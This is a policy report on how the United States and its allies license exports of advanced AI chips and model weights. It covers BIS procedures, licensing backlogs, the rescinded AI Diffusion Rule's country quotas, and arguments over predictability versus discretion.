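# Predictability of Export Licensing for AI Chips and Model Weights Among Allied States

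## How export licences work

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, software or technology to a foreign place or person. Most exports do not need one. Governments keep lists of arms and of dual-use items, meaning products with both civilian and military uses, and a company has to apply for a licence before selling a listed item to certain countries or customers. In October 2022 the United States added the most advanced AI chips to its list, mainly to keep them out of Chinese military programmes.

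US export licensing affects buyers far beyond China, because the strongest chips and AI models are mostly American or depend on American technology. A data-centre company in Singapore may need US permission to buy them, as may a South Korean chipmaker that wants new machines for its plant in China. South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore is a close security partner. Outright refusals are rare. The United States turned down 2% of applications in fiscal year 2023. A buyer planning a data centre worries more about how long a decision will take and whether it will still hold in three years. Licensing is predictable when an applicant can foresee its outcome, timing and duration from published rules and past practice.

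The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department licenses arms separately under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and checks foreign buyers through its "Blue Lantern" programme, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Arms controls also tend to apply to any larger product that contains a controlled component. Allies have disputes and exemptions specific to arms, including Germany's refusals to its partners and the AUKUS exemption for Britain and Australia.

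### What the United States controls

BIS gives each controlled product a code. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. Other codes cover software and "technology", which here means the know-how to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sharing that know-how with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Exporters asked BIS to exempt civilian computers that contain a single controlled chip. BIS declined in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) because an exemption would let buyers get the chip by ordering the computer.

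Model weights are the numbers inside a trained AI model that determine its output. In January 2025 BIS created a code, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers do not release them. The code was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced, and it ended when BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

For chips the dividing line is computing power, and the American measure of it is total processing performance (TPP):

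TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, summed over all its processing units. The formula doubles this figure because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers used. BIS adopted TPP in 2023 because exporters had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations" in the old measure, "bits × TOPS".

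Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 16,000. NVIDIA (2024) lists its peak speed on 16-bit numbers as 2,000 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Without sparsity the speed is 1,000 trillion operations, or 500 trillion multiply-accumulates, per second, so TPP = 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same result, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. A later NVIDIA datasheet lists slightly lower speeds, which give a TPP of about 15,800. Both results are more than three times the original limit of October 2022, which was 4,800 on the old measure.

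Whether a powerful chip needs a licence depends on its destination and its buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups. Close partners are in A:5 and A:6, countries under a US arms embargo, including China, are in D:5, and countries that Washington designates as supporting terrorism are in E:1. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now need a licence for advanced AI chips whoever the buyer is. Elsewhere, a licence is still required if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. A German firm in Munich can therefore usually buy H100s without a licence, but a Chinese firm's Munich subsidiary cannot.

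### Foreign-made goods and re-exports

Many chips that Americans design are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States. US rules still cover them if they are what BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* call a "direct product". A foreign-made chip qualifies if its maker used certain US technology or software to produce it, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Nearly all advanced factories use such technology or equipment. The rules cover an AI chip only if the seller also knows that it is going to a listed destination, or to a company with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A chip that falls under the EAR doesn't always need a licence, but the seller has to check whether it does.

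Re-export, or sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another, can also need American permission, so a company in an allied state can break US law without dealing with any American. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives two examples. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and automotive software in plants with the kind of equipment just described, and Bosch knew that China's Huawei or its affiliates would use the products. The sales needed US licences, and Bosch paid a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, had moved assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff judged the machines Korean and shipped them to a blacklisted customer, but BIS judged them American. In February 2026 BIS collected about $252 million, which was twice the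 value of the sales and the most the law allows.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a locally owned data centre in Singapore, which in November 2026 was added to the destinations that require a licence for such chips. The company first classifies the product. If it is unsure of the code, it can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer. It then checks the destination, screens the customer against the US blacklists, mainly the Entity List, and looks for a licence exception, a published rule that allows exports without an individual licence on stated conditions. If it finds none, it applies through the online system SNAP-R, for which there is no fee. BIS filing instructions in force in August 2026 also required the application to state the order's total TPP, here 16 million.

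*Part 750* of the EAR sets a limit of 90 days from when BIS registers an application to decide the case or refer it to the President, and divides those days among the stages of processing.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Defense, Energy and State recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
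| A dissenting department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting department may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A last appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

Only a disputed case goes through every stage of review. A department that stays silent for its 30 days loses its say, and one that wants a denial must cite a legal basis for it. The procedure is tight on paper, and Congress has declared in *United States Code · Title 50* that the government should generally finish its review within 30 days.

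The clock stops, however, while BIS waits for information from the applicant and while officials check the customer before approval. It also stops while the US government seeks assurances from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the goods, or consults other governments under an existing arrangement. The last two pauses matter most for allies. American officials have deadlines for requesting an assurance and for issuing the licence once it arrives, but the foreign government has no deadline for replying, so a sale to an ally can take well over 90 days without anyone breaking the rule.

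If BIS intends to deny an application, it must notify the applicant within five days of deciding and give its reasons as far as national security and foreign policy permit. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

An approved licence normally runs for four years, fixes the parties, use, quantity and dollar value, and may carry detailed conditions. Under a January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026), for example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised use of the chips over a network. Checks continue after delivery. In fiscal year 2025 officials made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54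 of them after shipment, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*.

The main weakness for a planner is that the processing rules allow any licence to be revised, suspended or revoked "without notice". BIS can order back a shipment on the high seas. A planner therefore cannot be certain that a four-year licence will last four years, and how far to rely on it depends on how often the government has used that power.

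### Processing times and the backlog

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023, when it handled 37,943 of them. The average rose to 60 days in calendar year 2024 and 62 in 2025, when BIS handled about 30,500 applications. The agency calls this expeditious because 62 days is well under 90, and says a 43-day government shutdown slowed processing in the last quarter of 2025. Critics compare the 62-day average with the earlier 38, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). By BIS's figures, though, nearly all of the slowdown came before the change of administration in January 2025.

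Around 5 February 2025, BIS paused its review of many licence applications without announcing it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) quotes an industry official with more than two decades in export controls as saying, "I've never seen them stop like this." The pause was still in force in March. By August, thousands of applications were stalled, and a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

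Surveys from 2026 found much longer waits than the official average. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 large American technology exporters between January and March. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of firms reported an average review of more than 180 days, a third reported 300 days or more, and only 22% reported 90 days or less. In an August survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, 95% of 31 firms that sell to China reported delays (WXXI News, *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, 2026). The council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some of their applications had been pending for one to two years, and that most of the firms said comparable ones used to take one to three months.

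The official average and the survey figures can both be right. The official average covers only applications that BIS processed during the year, so it excludes a case that has sat untouched for 14 months. The surveys are biased toward long waits, because trade associations distributed the CSIS questionnaire, two-thirds of the respondents were in semiconductors, and firms with a grievance were more likely to reply. Exporters with China as a main market also reported longer waits, with a median of 210 days compared with 135 for the rest, though the second group had only seven members.

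It is hard to tell how much of this falls on allies, because CSIS could not separate their cases from the others. The best figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. An unnamed person familiar with BIS's work said that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. Both statements appear in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics. If the unnamed person is correct, the 76-day average covers only a small, unusually sensitive group of sales. Even so, most allied governments finish their own reviews within 60 days, according to the CSIS respondents who knew those systems.

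Explanations for the licensing delays differ. BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024, and an office set up to work with allies on export controls stood empty. Several people told Bloomberg that the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence. The administration's defenders say closer control was overdue and deny that it caused a backlog. BIS points out in its annual report that the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, compared with 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. That is a serious argument for slower decisions on Huawei, but it has little bearing on exports to allies, such as a sensor for Canada.

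### Ways to spare allies individual licences

Governments have long tried to exempt trusted destinations from individual licensing. The United States does this mainly through licence exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* reports that in September 2024 BIS imposed worldwide controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and other new technologies, and in the same rule created an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). A country that adopts equivalent controls can receive the items without individual licences. BIS publishes the list of qualifying countries, so exporters can check whether a destination is covered, and allied governments know what they must do to be added.

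A validated end-user is a named foreign customer that BIS has approved in advance, so suppliers can ship it specified goods without a licence for each sale. BIS aims to settle requests for this status within 30 days. The status is convenient for a large factory that needs thousands of deliveries, but a single notice can end the exemption for all of them. In 2025 BIS withdrew the status from plants in China, affecting Samsung and SK Hynix.

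The European equivalent is the general licence, which any exporter may use on its published terms. The EU's general authorisation EU001 covers most listed dual-use items bound for nine destinations: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain issues open general export licences, which require a company to register once and keep records for inspectors. Japan's list of trusted countries has a similar effect. Governments can narrow any of these arrangements, but to narrow a general licence they must change a public document, so exporters can see the change.

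### Ways to tighten quickly

An interim final rule takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. The November 2026 rule that brought in Singapore, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), became public on 16 November and took effect when it was published on 19 November, with a 60-day comment period. Such rules take effect quickly because advance notice of a ban gives the buyers it targets time to stock up. But they can stay interim for years. The October 2022 chip controls were an interim final rule. BIS answered the comments a year later in further interim rules, then corrected those in another, which BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* announced with a comment deadline of April 2024.

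BIS can act even faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement binds that company at once, without a published rule. In April 2025 the government restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip built to stay under the published limits for China, by notifying the company directly. BIS lists the restriction among its achievements for the year, but the same report's list of regulatory changes includes no rule on the H20. Letters appeal to the agency because they can stop one product while officials are still drafting a general rule. Foreign customers and rival chipmakers learn of the new limit only if the recipient discloses it.

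Governments can also loosen export controls by announcement. In May 2025 BIS said in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters who ignored it during that time were relying on the agency's statement.

### Six questions for every case

Predictability has several parts, and a government can do well on one and badly on another. Six questions separate them:

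1. How much notice did companies and allied governments get before the terms changed?
2. Had the government published the criteria for its decisions?
3. How long did decisions take?
4. Did the government give reasons to those it refused or cut off?
5. Did existing contracts, and goods already ordered, keep their protection?
6. How soon did the government reverse the policy?

Informal licensing, which settles cases by letters, waivers, assurances, consultation or political deals, has a mixed record. Several people told Bloomberg that when companies complained to Kessler about delays, he told them to call him to get a licence approved. Calling him may be the quickest way to get a decision, but there are no published criteria for such approvals. Some firms in the CSIS survey had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn where their applications stood, which smaller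 firms can rarely afford. Assurances can also take time to produce licences. Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that the government had promised licences for the H20, but it still had none at the end of the month.

A negotiated deal can give an ally months of warning, a fixed quantity and a named official to call when a shipment is held up, none of which the formal route guarantees. The November 2026 rule came with three days' notice. It is public and long, but it subjects applications from certain data centres to "case-by-case" review and, as Legal 500 notes, does not settle which factors BIS will weigh.

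## Why allies want predictable licences, and why governments keep discretion

A data centre needs land, buildings, cooling and a grid connection before it can use AI chips. Its owner often pays for these while the chip licence is still pending, and cannot recover most of the money if the licence never comes. The argument for predictable licensing starts with these sunk costs.

### From sunk costs to cooperation

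A buyer who can tell from published criteria that it will get a licence can commit money early. It then has a lot to lose from breaking the licence terms, because future shipments depend on its good standing. This gives it a reason to screen customers, open its books to inspectors and report unusual orders. The US government needs this help because its own end-use checks can't cover everything American firms sell abroad. When it grants licences on the terms it promised, later buyers trust its promises more and commit sooner.

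The claims about sunk investment are firmer than those about cooperation, though *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the latter some support. Washington extended its chip controls to third countries because it feared diversion, in which chips reach barred Chinese users through approved buyers. The paper argues that many buyers in those countries would want a way to prove that they comply with their licences. But the allies that make chips and chipmaking machines have other motives. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes their participation in the American controls to shared concern about China and to alliance politics. Both motives could persist even if licensing were quite erratic.

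### A worked example

The figures here are invented for illustration. A company in an allied state can build a data-centre site for $400 million. If it gets a licence, it pays $600 million for chips on delivery, and the finished centre is worth $1,150 million. If it doesn't, the empty site is worth $100 million. Call the risk of refusal p. In millions of dollars, building now is worth:

(1 − p) × (1,150 − 600) + p × 100 − 400 = 150 − 450p

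The company could instead wait a year for the licence decision and build only if the answer is yes. It then never loses money, but its profit of $150 million comes a year later. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a dollar next year worth 90 cents today, waiting is worth:

0.9 × (1 − p) × 150 = 135(1 − p)

| Risk of refusal | Build now | Wait a year | Get the decision today |
|---|---|---|---|
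| 2% | 141.0 | 132.3 | 147.0 |
| 5% | 127.5 | 128.3 | 142.5 |
| 10% | 105.0 | 121.5 | 135.0 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 108.0 | 120.0 |
| 33% | 0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Building makes money on average until the risk reaches 33%, but waiting is the better choice once the risk passes about 5%. A company facing a 10% risk therefore doesn't build, even though the project would be profitable on average. To get the site built now at a 20% risk, a host government would have to add $48 million, on condition that work starts this year. At a 10% risk, a prompt answer is worth $13.5 million more than the same answer a year later, even if the odds are unchanged.

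The 5% figure is sensitive to the assumptions. If the decision takes two years, waiting becomes less attractive and the threshold rises to nearly 9%, so slow licensing pushes some buyers to build before they know the outcome. A company that fears losing its customers to a faster rival may not be able to wait, and its threshold rises towards 33%. Because AI demand is so strong, many data-centre builders are probably in that position.

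The company builds at the 2% refusal rate of fiscal year 2023, so the ordinary refusal rate is unlikely to deter allied buyers. They have more reason to fear a change in the terms, which refusal rates do not measure.

The example also shows why a promise to license is hard to believe. Before it builds, the company would give up at most $150 million for a guaranteed licence. Once the site is built, a licence raises its value from $100 million to $550 million, after paying for the chips, so the company would give up as much as $450 million. The licensing government can then ask for three times as much, whether in money, policy or access. A buyer who expects this will not build, and the government loses the deal because it kept its discretion.

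Governments can make licensing more predictable through what economists call a credible commitment, an arrangement that leaves a government worse off if it later breaks its promise. A treaty, a statute or a clause protecting existing contracts can do this, but US export law contains few such arrangements. BIS can revoke a licence without notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the legal authority behind the AI Diffusion Rule stayed intact when BIS gave up the rule, so a later administration could write another. A published rule therefore doesn't bind the government, though reversing one publicly does political damage.

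### What investors do when a promise can lapse

The example has the same structure as one in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990), in which a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. Building now has an expected gain of $300, while waiting to see the new price has an expected gain of $386. By ordinary accounting, the factory is worth building at any cost up to $1,100, but the owner should build at once only if it costs less than $642.

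Related work suggests that the effect can be large. Simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its costs. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the theory at book length in *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck concluded that a government that wants investment may get more of it through stability and credibility than through tax incentives, but he also called the gap between the theory and the evidence disturbing.

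Some of the missing evidence has since come from tariffs. From 1980 the United States charged Chinese goods its normal low rates, but that status was temporary. In the 1990s, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress voted every year on whether to end it, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so three times. China never lost the status, but if it had, the average tariff would have risen from 4% to 31%. The threat ended when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and the low rates became permanent.

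Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this episode to isolate the effect of the threat, since the tariffs that exporters actually paid hardly moved. They compared 3,211 categories of goods and found that exports to the United States grew faster between 2000 and 2005 where the threatened tariff had been higher. Several checks point to the threat as the cause:

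- The difference became significant only in 2002, after China had joined.
- It appeared only in industries where firms have to sink money to start exporting.
- Chinese exports to the European Union and Japan showed no such pattern.
- Nor did exports from Taiwan, which joined the WTO a month after China but had never faced the yearly votes.

By their estimate, exporters had behaved as if the chance of losing the low tariffs were about 13% a year. Ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by nearly 40% and accounted for over a third of their growth in those five years. Removing the risk itself produced 71% of the gain, and the rest came from a lower tariff on average.

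The 13% is inferred from a model, not reported by exporters, and it concerns an adversary's access to a market rather than an ally's access to chips. It still matters for licensing because it suggests that exporters had a large fear of something that never happened. At a 13% risk, the company in the worked example would wait.

The nearest comparison among allies is Portugal's accession to the European Community in 1986. Portugal was already a NATO partner of nearly all the Community's members, and its exporters had preferential access. Handley and Limão (2012), in *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty*, found that accession removed uncertainty about whether those preferences would last, and that this accounted for a large part of the growth in exporting that their model predicted. Handley, in *Exporting Under Trade Policy Uncertainty*, estimated that accession cut the probability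 of a return to higher tariffs by up to 24%, and that more firms entered the Community's market than tariff cuts alone would have drawn in. So friendly governments with low trade barriers can still gain from making those terms secure.

Research on export controls has mostly asked how they affect China or the chip industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises two CSIS studies from 2024. In one, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch warned that lost sales can weaken American firms by cutting the revenue that pays for their research. In the other, Schumacher found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. Neither study measures whether allied buyers put off building data centres, so the case for predictability relies heavily on the tariff studies.

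### What quiet arrangements add, and what they lack

Much licensing among allies relies on consultation and routine waivers, which have advantages. An official who knows the file can release a held shipment in a day, and a minister can agree to drop a Chinese customer without having to defend the decision in parliament. Governments also like to settle such matters privately. According to Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), governments that yield to pressure don't want their voters or other states to know, and those that apply it often want to spare a long-standing ally embarrassment.

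An official's informal assurance is least reliable after the official leaves. A successor isn't bound by it, a court has no text to apply, and a bank can't lend against a spoken promise. Even repeated renewal may not reassure businesses. China's tariff status in the United States depended in effect on a waiver that was repeatedly renewed, but the businesses that relied on it did not consider it safe. The head of the toy company Tyco told a Senate hearing in 1996 that "conditionality means uncertainty".

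If renewing a waiver made the next renewal more credible, as keeping a promise is said to do, exporters' fear should have faded as the renewals accumulated. Handley and Limão found that the threat of non-renewal held trade back about as much in 2001 as in 1996. Trust may grow when a government keeps a commitment it could be blamed for breaking, but hardly grow when it repeats a favour. Allies might trust a friendly government more than Chinese exporters trusted Congress, but they would be relying on the friendship rather than the waiver.

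### The case for discretion

A chip designer or smuggler can see from a published threshold exactly what is still allowed. Nvidia's H20 was legal to sell to China until Washington closed the gap by letter. A diverter can likewise use a published list of countries that need no licence to choose where to register a shell company. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also reports a warning from Whitney and colleagues that Chinese firms will "design around" the controls or "design out" the controlled parts, and that the controls will lose force over time. A cautious firm has to stay well within a limit if nobody outside the government knows quite where it is.

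Officials also can't always explain why they refuse a licence. If intelligence shows that a buyer is a front for a Chinese military supplier, explaining the refusal warns the supplier and may expose the source. In such cases, a rule requiring the government to explain every refusal, or to honour every existing contract, would protect the supplier.

Governments also keep discretion because a new AI model can change what an attacker can do much faster than BIS can settle a rule. In June 2026 the US government used a letter to require a licence for any foreign access to Mythos and Fable, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Discretion can also help buyers, since an official can approve a sale that the rule's drafters did not foresee and a rigid rule would have blocked.

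Governments also keep discretion because it gives them leverage. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their evidence comes from the bank-messaging service SWIFT and from the internet, and they note that the argument fails where supply is spread out, as in the oil market. The supply of advanced chips is highly concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts three companies making cutting-edge logic chips in 2023: TSMC, which dominates, Samsung and Intel. A licence requirement gives Washington both kinds of power, because it can refuse the sale and learns from the application who is buying what, and for what use. A government that promised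 every licence in advance would give up the power to refuse and much of the power to monitor.

Such leverage may work best on allies. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) explains why with a model in which both governments anticipate future disputes. An adversary resists pressure because conceding now would weaken it in those disputes. An ally expects few of them, so it weighs what it would lose by yielding against what it would lose by holding out, and often yields. Governments threaten allies less often, and tend to do so only when the ally would lose much and they would lose little, but they win larger concessions when they do. Statistical tests in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) support the model.

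Iraq and Israel illustrate the contrast. United Nations sanctions after 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product but won no significant concession by themselves. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, an ally, over new settlements in the occupied territories. Israeli voters replaced the government in June 1992, and by August the new one had agreed to a settlement freeze. The pressure was painful for Israel, and a former Israeli defence minister called it unprecedented interference in the country's politics.

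Threatening sanctions is often enough to win concessions. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a government that intends to give in has good reason to do so before they start. Drezner tested this on American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, and found that threats that ended without sanctions won significantly larger concessions than sanctions the government imposed. Public records miss most such episodes. The standard data set had only five among 116 cases, one of them American pressure on South Korea in 1975. If licensing works the same way, a list of refusals will understate what discretion achieves, and a binding promise to license would remove the threat that wins concessions.

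The same theories imply that pressure on allies has limits. Allies yield in Drezner's model because they expect little conflict, so a government that threatens them every year will lead them to expect more conflict and will win fewer concessions. Farrell and Newman warn that states stay in a network only while leaving would be worse, and that allies are the most likely to build a replacement because they control important hubs or could build them. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European governments began to explore payment channels outside the American financial system, though with little practical effect in the short term. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already hold much of the chip supply chain. How much pressure they would accept before using that position against Washington is unknown, and the dispute over discretion depends largely on the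 answer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict speed up a rival's own innovation, and controls that are too loose let evasion continue. The best controls in the model combine well-judged enforcement with compliance costs that firms can manage. The model deals with a rival, but an ally has an easier option than developing everything itself, because it can buy from another ally.

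### What each side expects of the cases

Both sides expect an ally to comply soon after a sudden tightening of export controls, so quick compliance doesn't settle the argument. They disagree about what happens in the years that follow.

If the case for predictability is right, allied buyers will delay or shrink projects even when their licences are eventually granted. Returning to the old terms will not restore trust, and allied governments will pay for alternatives that are more expensive or worse. A published exemption will also attract more investment than an equally generous private assurance.

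If the case for discretion is right, allies will complain and negotiate but keep buying, because nobody else sells anything as good. Washington will get something it wanted, such as tighter controls on China or better information about who holds the chips. Trade will recover soon after the terms ease, and diverters will get around the clearest published rules fastest.

The AI cases began only in 2022, so they are better evidence of the bargaining than of the aftermath. When investors turn to another supplier, the shift takes years to appear in trade figures, so the older cases on chip materials, satellites and arms are more useful for studying the aftermath.

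## The AI Diffusion Rule: country tiers published, shelved and withdrawn

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy through 2027. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, so the quotas never bound anyone. BIS had presented the quotas as a way to make licensing more predictable, but several allied governments complained that they could no longer tell how they would be treated.

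### Who needed a licence

Until 2025, American companies needed a licence to send advanced chips mainly when they were going to China, other countries under a US arms embargo or most of the Middle East, or to firms whose parent companies were in embargoed countries. BIS (2025) extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. The requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and somewhat weaker chips with a lot of computing power for their area. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

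| Destination | Licence needed? | How BIS would treat applications |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve European countries (Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden), five Asia-Pacific destinations (Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan) and Canada | No, if the buyer's parent company is also in a listed country | Presume approval |
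| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Yes | Presume denial |
| Everywhere else | Yes, except for small orders | Presume approval until the country reaches its quota, then deny |

The exemption applied only if both the buyer and its parent company were based in favoured countries. A Polish company's data centre in Berlin therefore did not qualify, although BIS would have presumed in favour of granting it a licence. Buyers who qualified had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone based outside the favoured countries without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such customers for training the most powerful models.

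### The quotas in H100s

Each country outside the favoured and embargoed groups had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 49,375

With the later datasheet's TPP of 15,800, the limit equals exactly 50,000 chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives 49,901 and estimates their cost at roughly $1.25 billion. The other limits convert the same way.

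| Limit | TPP | H100s, at 15,800 each |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country quota at its largest, with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One nationally approved operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

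The country quota was a total for all three years, and chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards it. The small-order allowance reset each January and did not use up the quota, so a university could have bought about 5,100 H100s by the end of 2027 without a licence. Subsidiaries of the same parent shared one allowance. Exporters could not use the allowance for sales through distributors, according to *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice about the government's export filing system.

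Published estimates of how many chips the quota allowed varied because newer chips are more powerful. CSIS calculated that 790 million TPP (total processing performance) would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. Those 13,000 GB300s have the same TPP as 50,000 H100s. The cap, which CSIS described as shrinking, would have shrunk only relative to the computing power that leading developers were using by 2027.

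The quota was also the same for every country, so within the EU, Luxembourg could buy as much as Poland. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that India and the Solomon Islands had the same allocation, and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS.

A government could raise its country's quota by up to 100% by giving the United States assurances, but the regulation did not specify what it had to promise. BIS included a list in the regulation for countries that had given assurances, which was empty on publication.

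### Approved data-centre operators

Large operators could avoid the quotas by becoming validated end-users. BIS created two versions of this status for data centres.

A universal authorisation let a company build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries with one approval, but only companies with parents in the United States or the 18 favoured countries could get one. Holders had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power in the United States and the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's whole quota.

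Companies from countries outside the favoured group could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time. Its limits rose every quarter until 2027 but, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, stayed one generation behind what BIS thought developers needed to train the most advanced models. The applicant's government also needed an arrangement with the United States, and the company could lose its authorisation if either government cancelled that arrangement.

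Operators had to meet the FedRAMP High security standard, keep server rooms windowless, and have either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. Applicants for a national authorisation had to show how they would prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

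The quota therefore capped only chips sold under ordinary licences. One nationally approved operator could hold more than six times the quota, and a country could host several. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, saw a benefit for American cloud companies, which could keep investing in most of the world without a separate licence for each project. Local rivals would have found it harder to qualify. CSIS noted that the American companies already routinely met most of the security requirements, while newcomers would have to build up to them and often replace cheap Chinese equipment. The easiest way for Poland to get a lot of chips would have been to host an American company's data centre.

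### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export some model weights, under the new code 4E091. The code covered models whose weights were not published and whose training had taken more than 10^26 computing operations. CSIS estimated that GPT-4 and other leading models of the time had used around a tenth of that, so the control was mostly aimed at models not yet released.

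A country under quota could still have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A single cluster using a country's whole quota of 50,000 would have reached the threshold in 23 days at peak speed, or in about ten weeks at a more realistic third of it. The chip quotas alone therefore could not keep countries below the threshold, so the rule also had to rely on its controls on weights.

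The rule would have let a French company receive controlled weights without a licence and even keep them in its own data centre in Poland, if the building met the security rules. A Polish company would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed its application with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered controlled weights produced abroad on American chips, so a Portuguese company that trained such a model in Lisbon would have needed a US licence to transfer the weights to another Portuguese company, again with a presumption of denial.

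Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. The EAR generally do not cover published information, and a licence cannot recall files that people around the world have already copied. BIS extended the same reasoning to closed models. According to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations was still free of control if the best open model was more powerful. Every stronger open release, including a Chinese one, would have raised the threshold for control.

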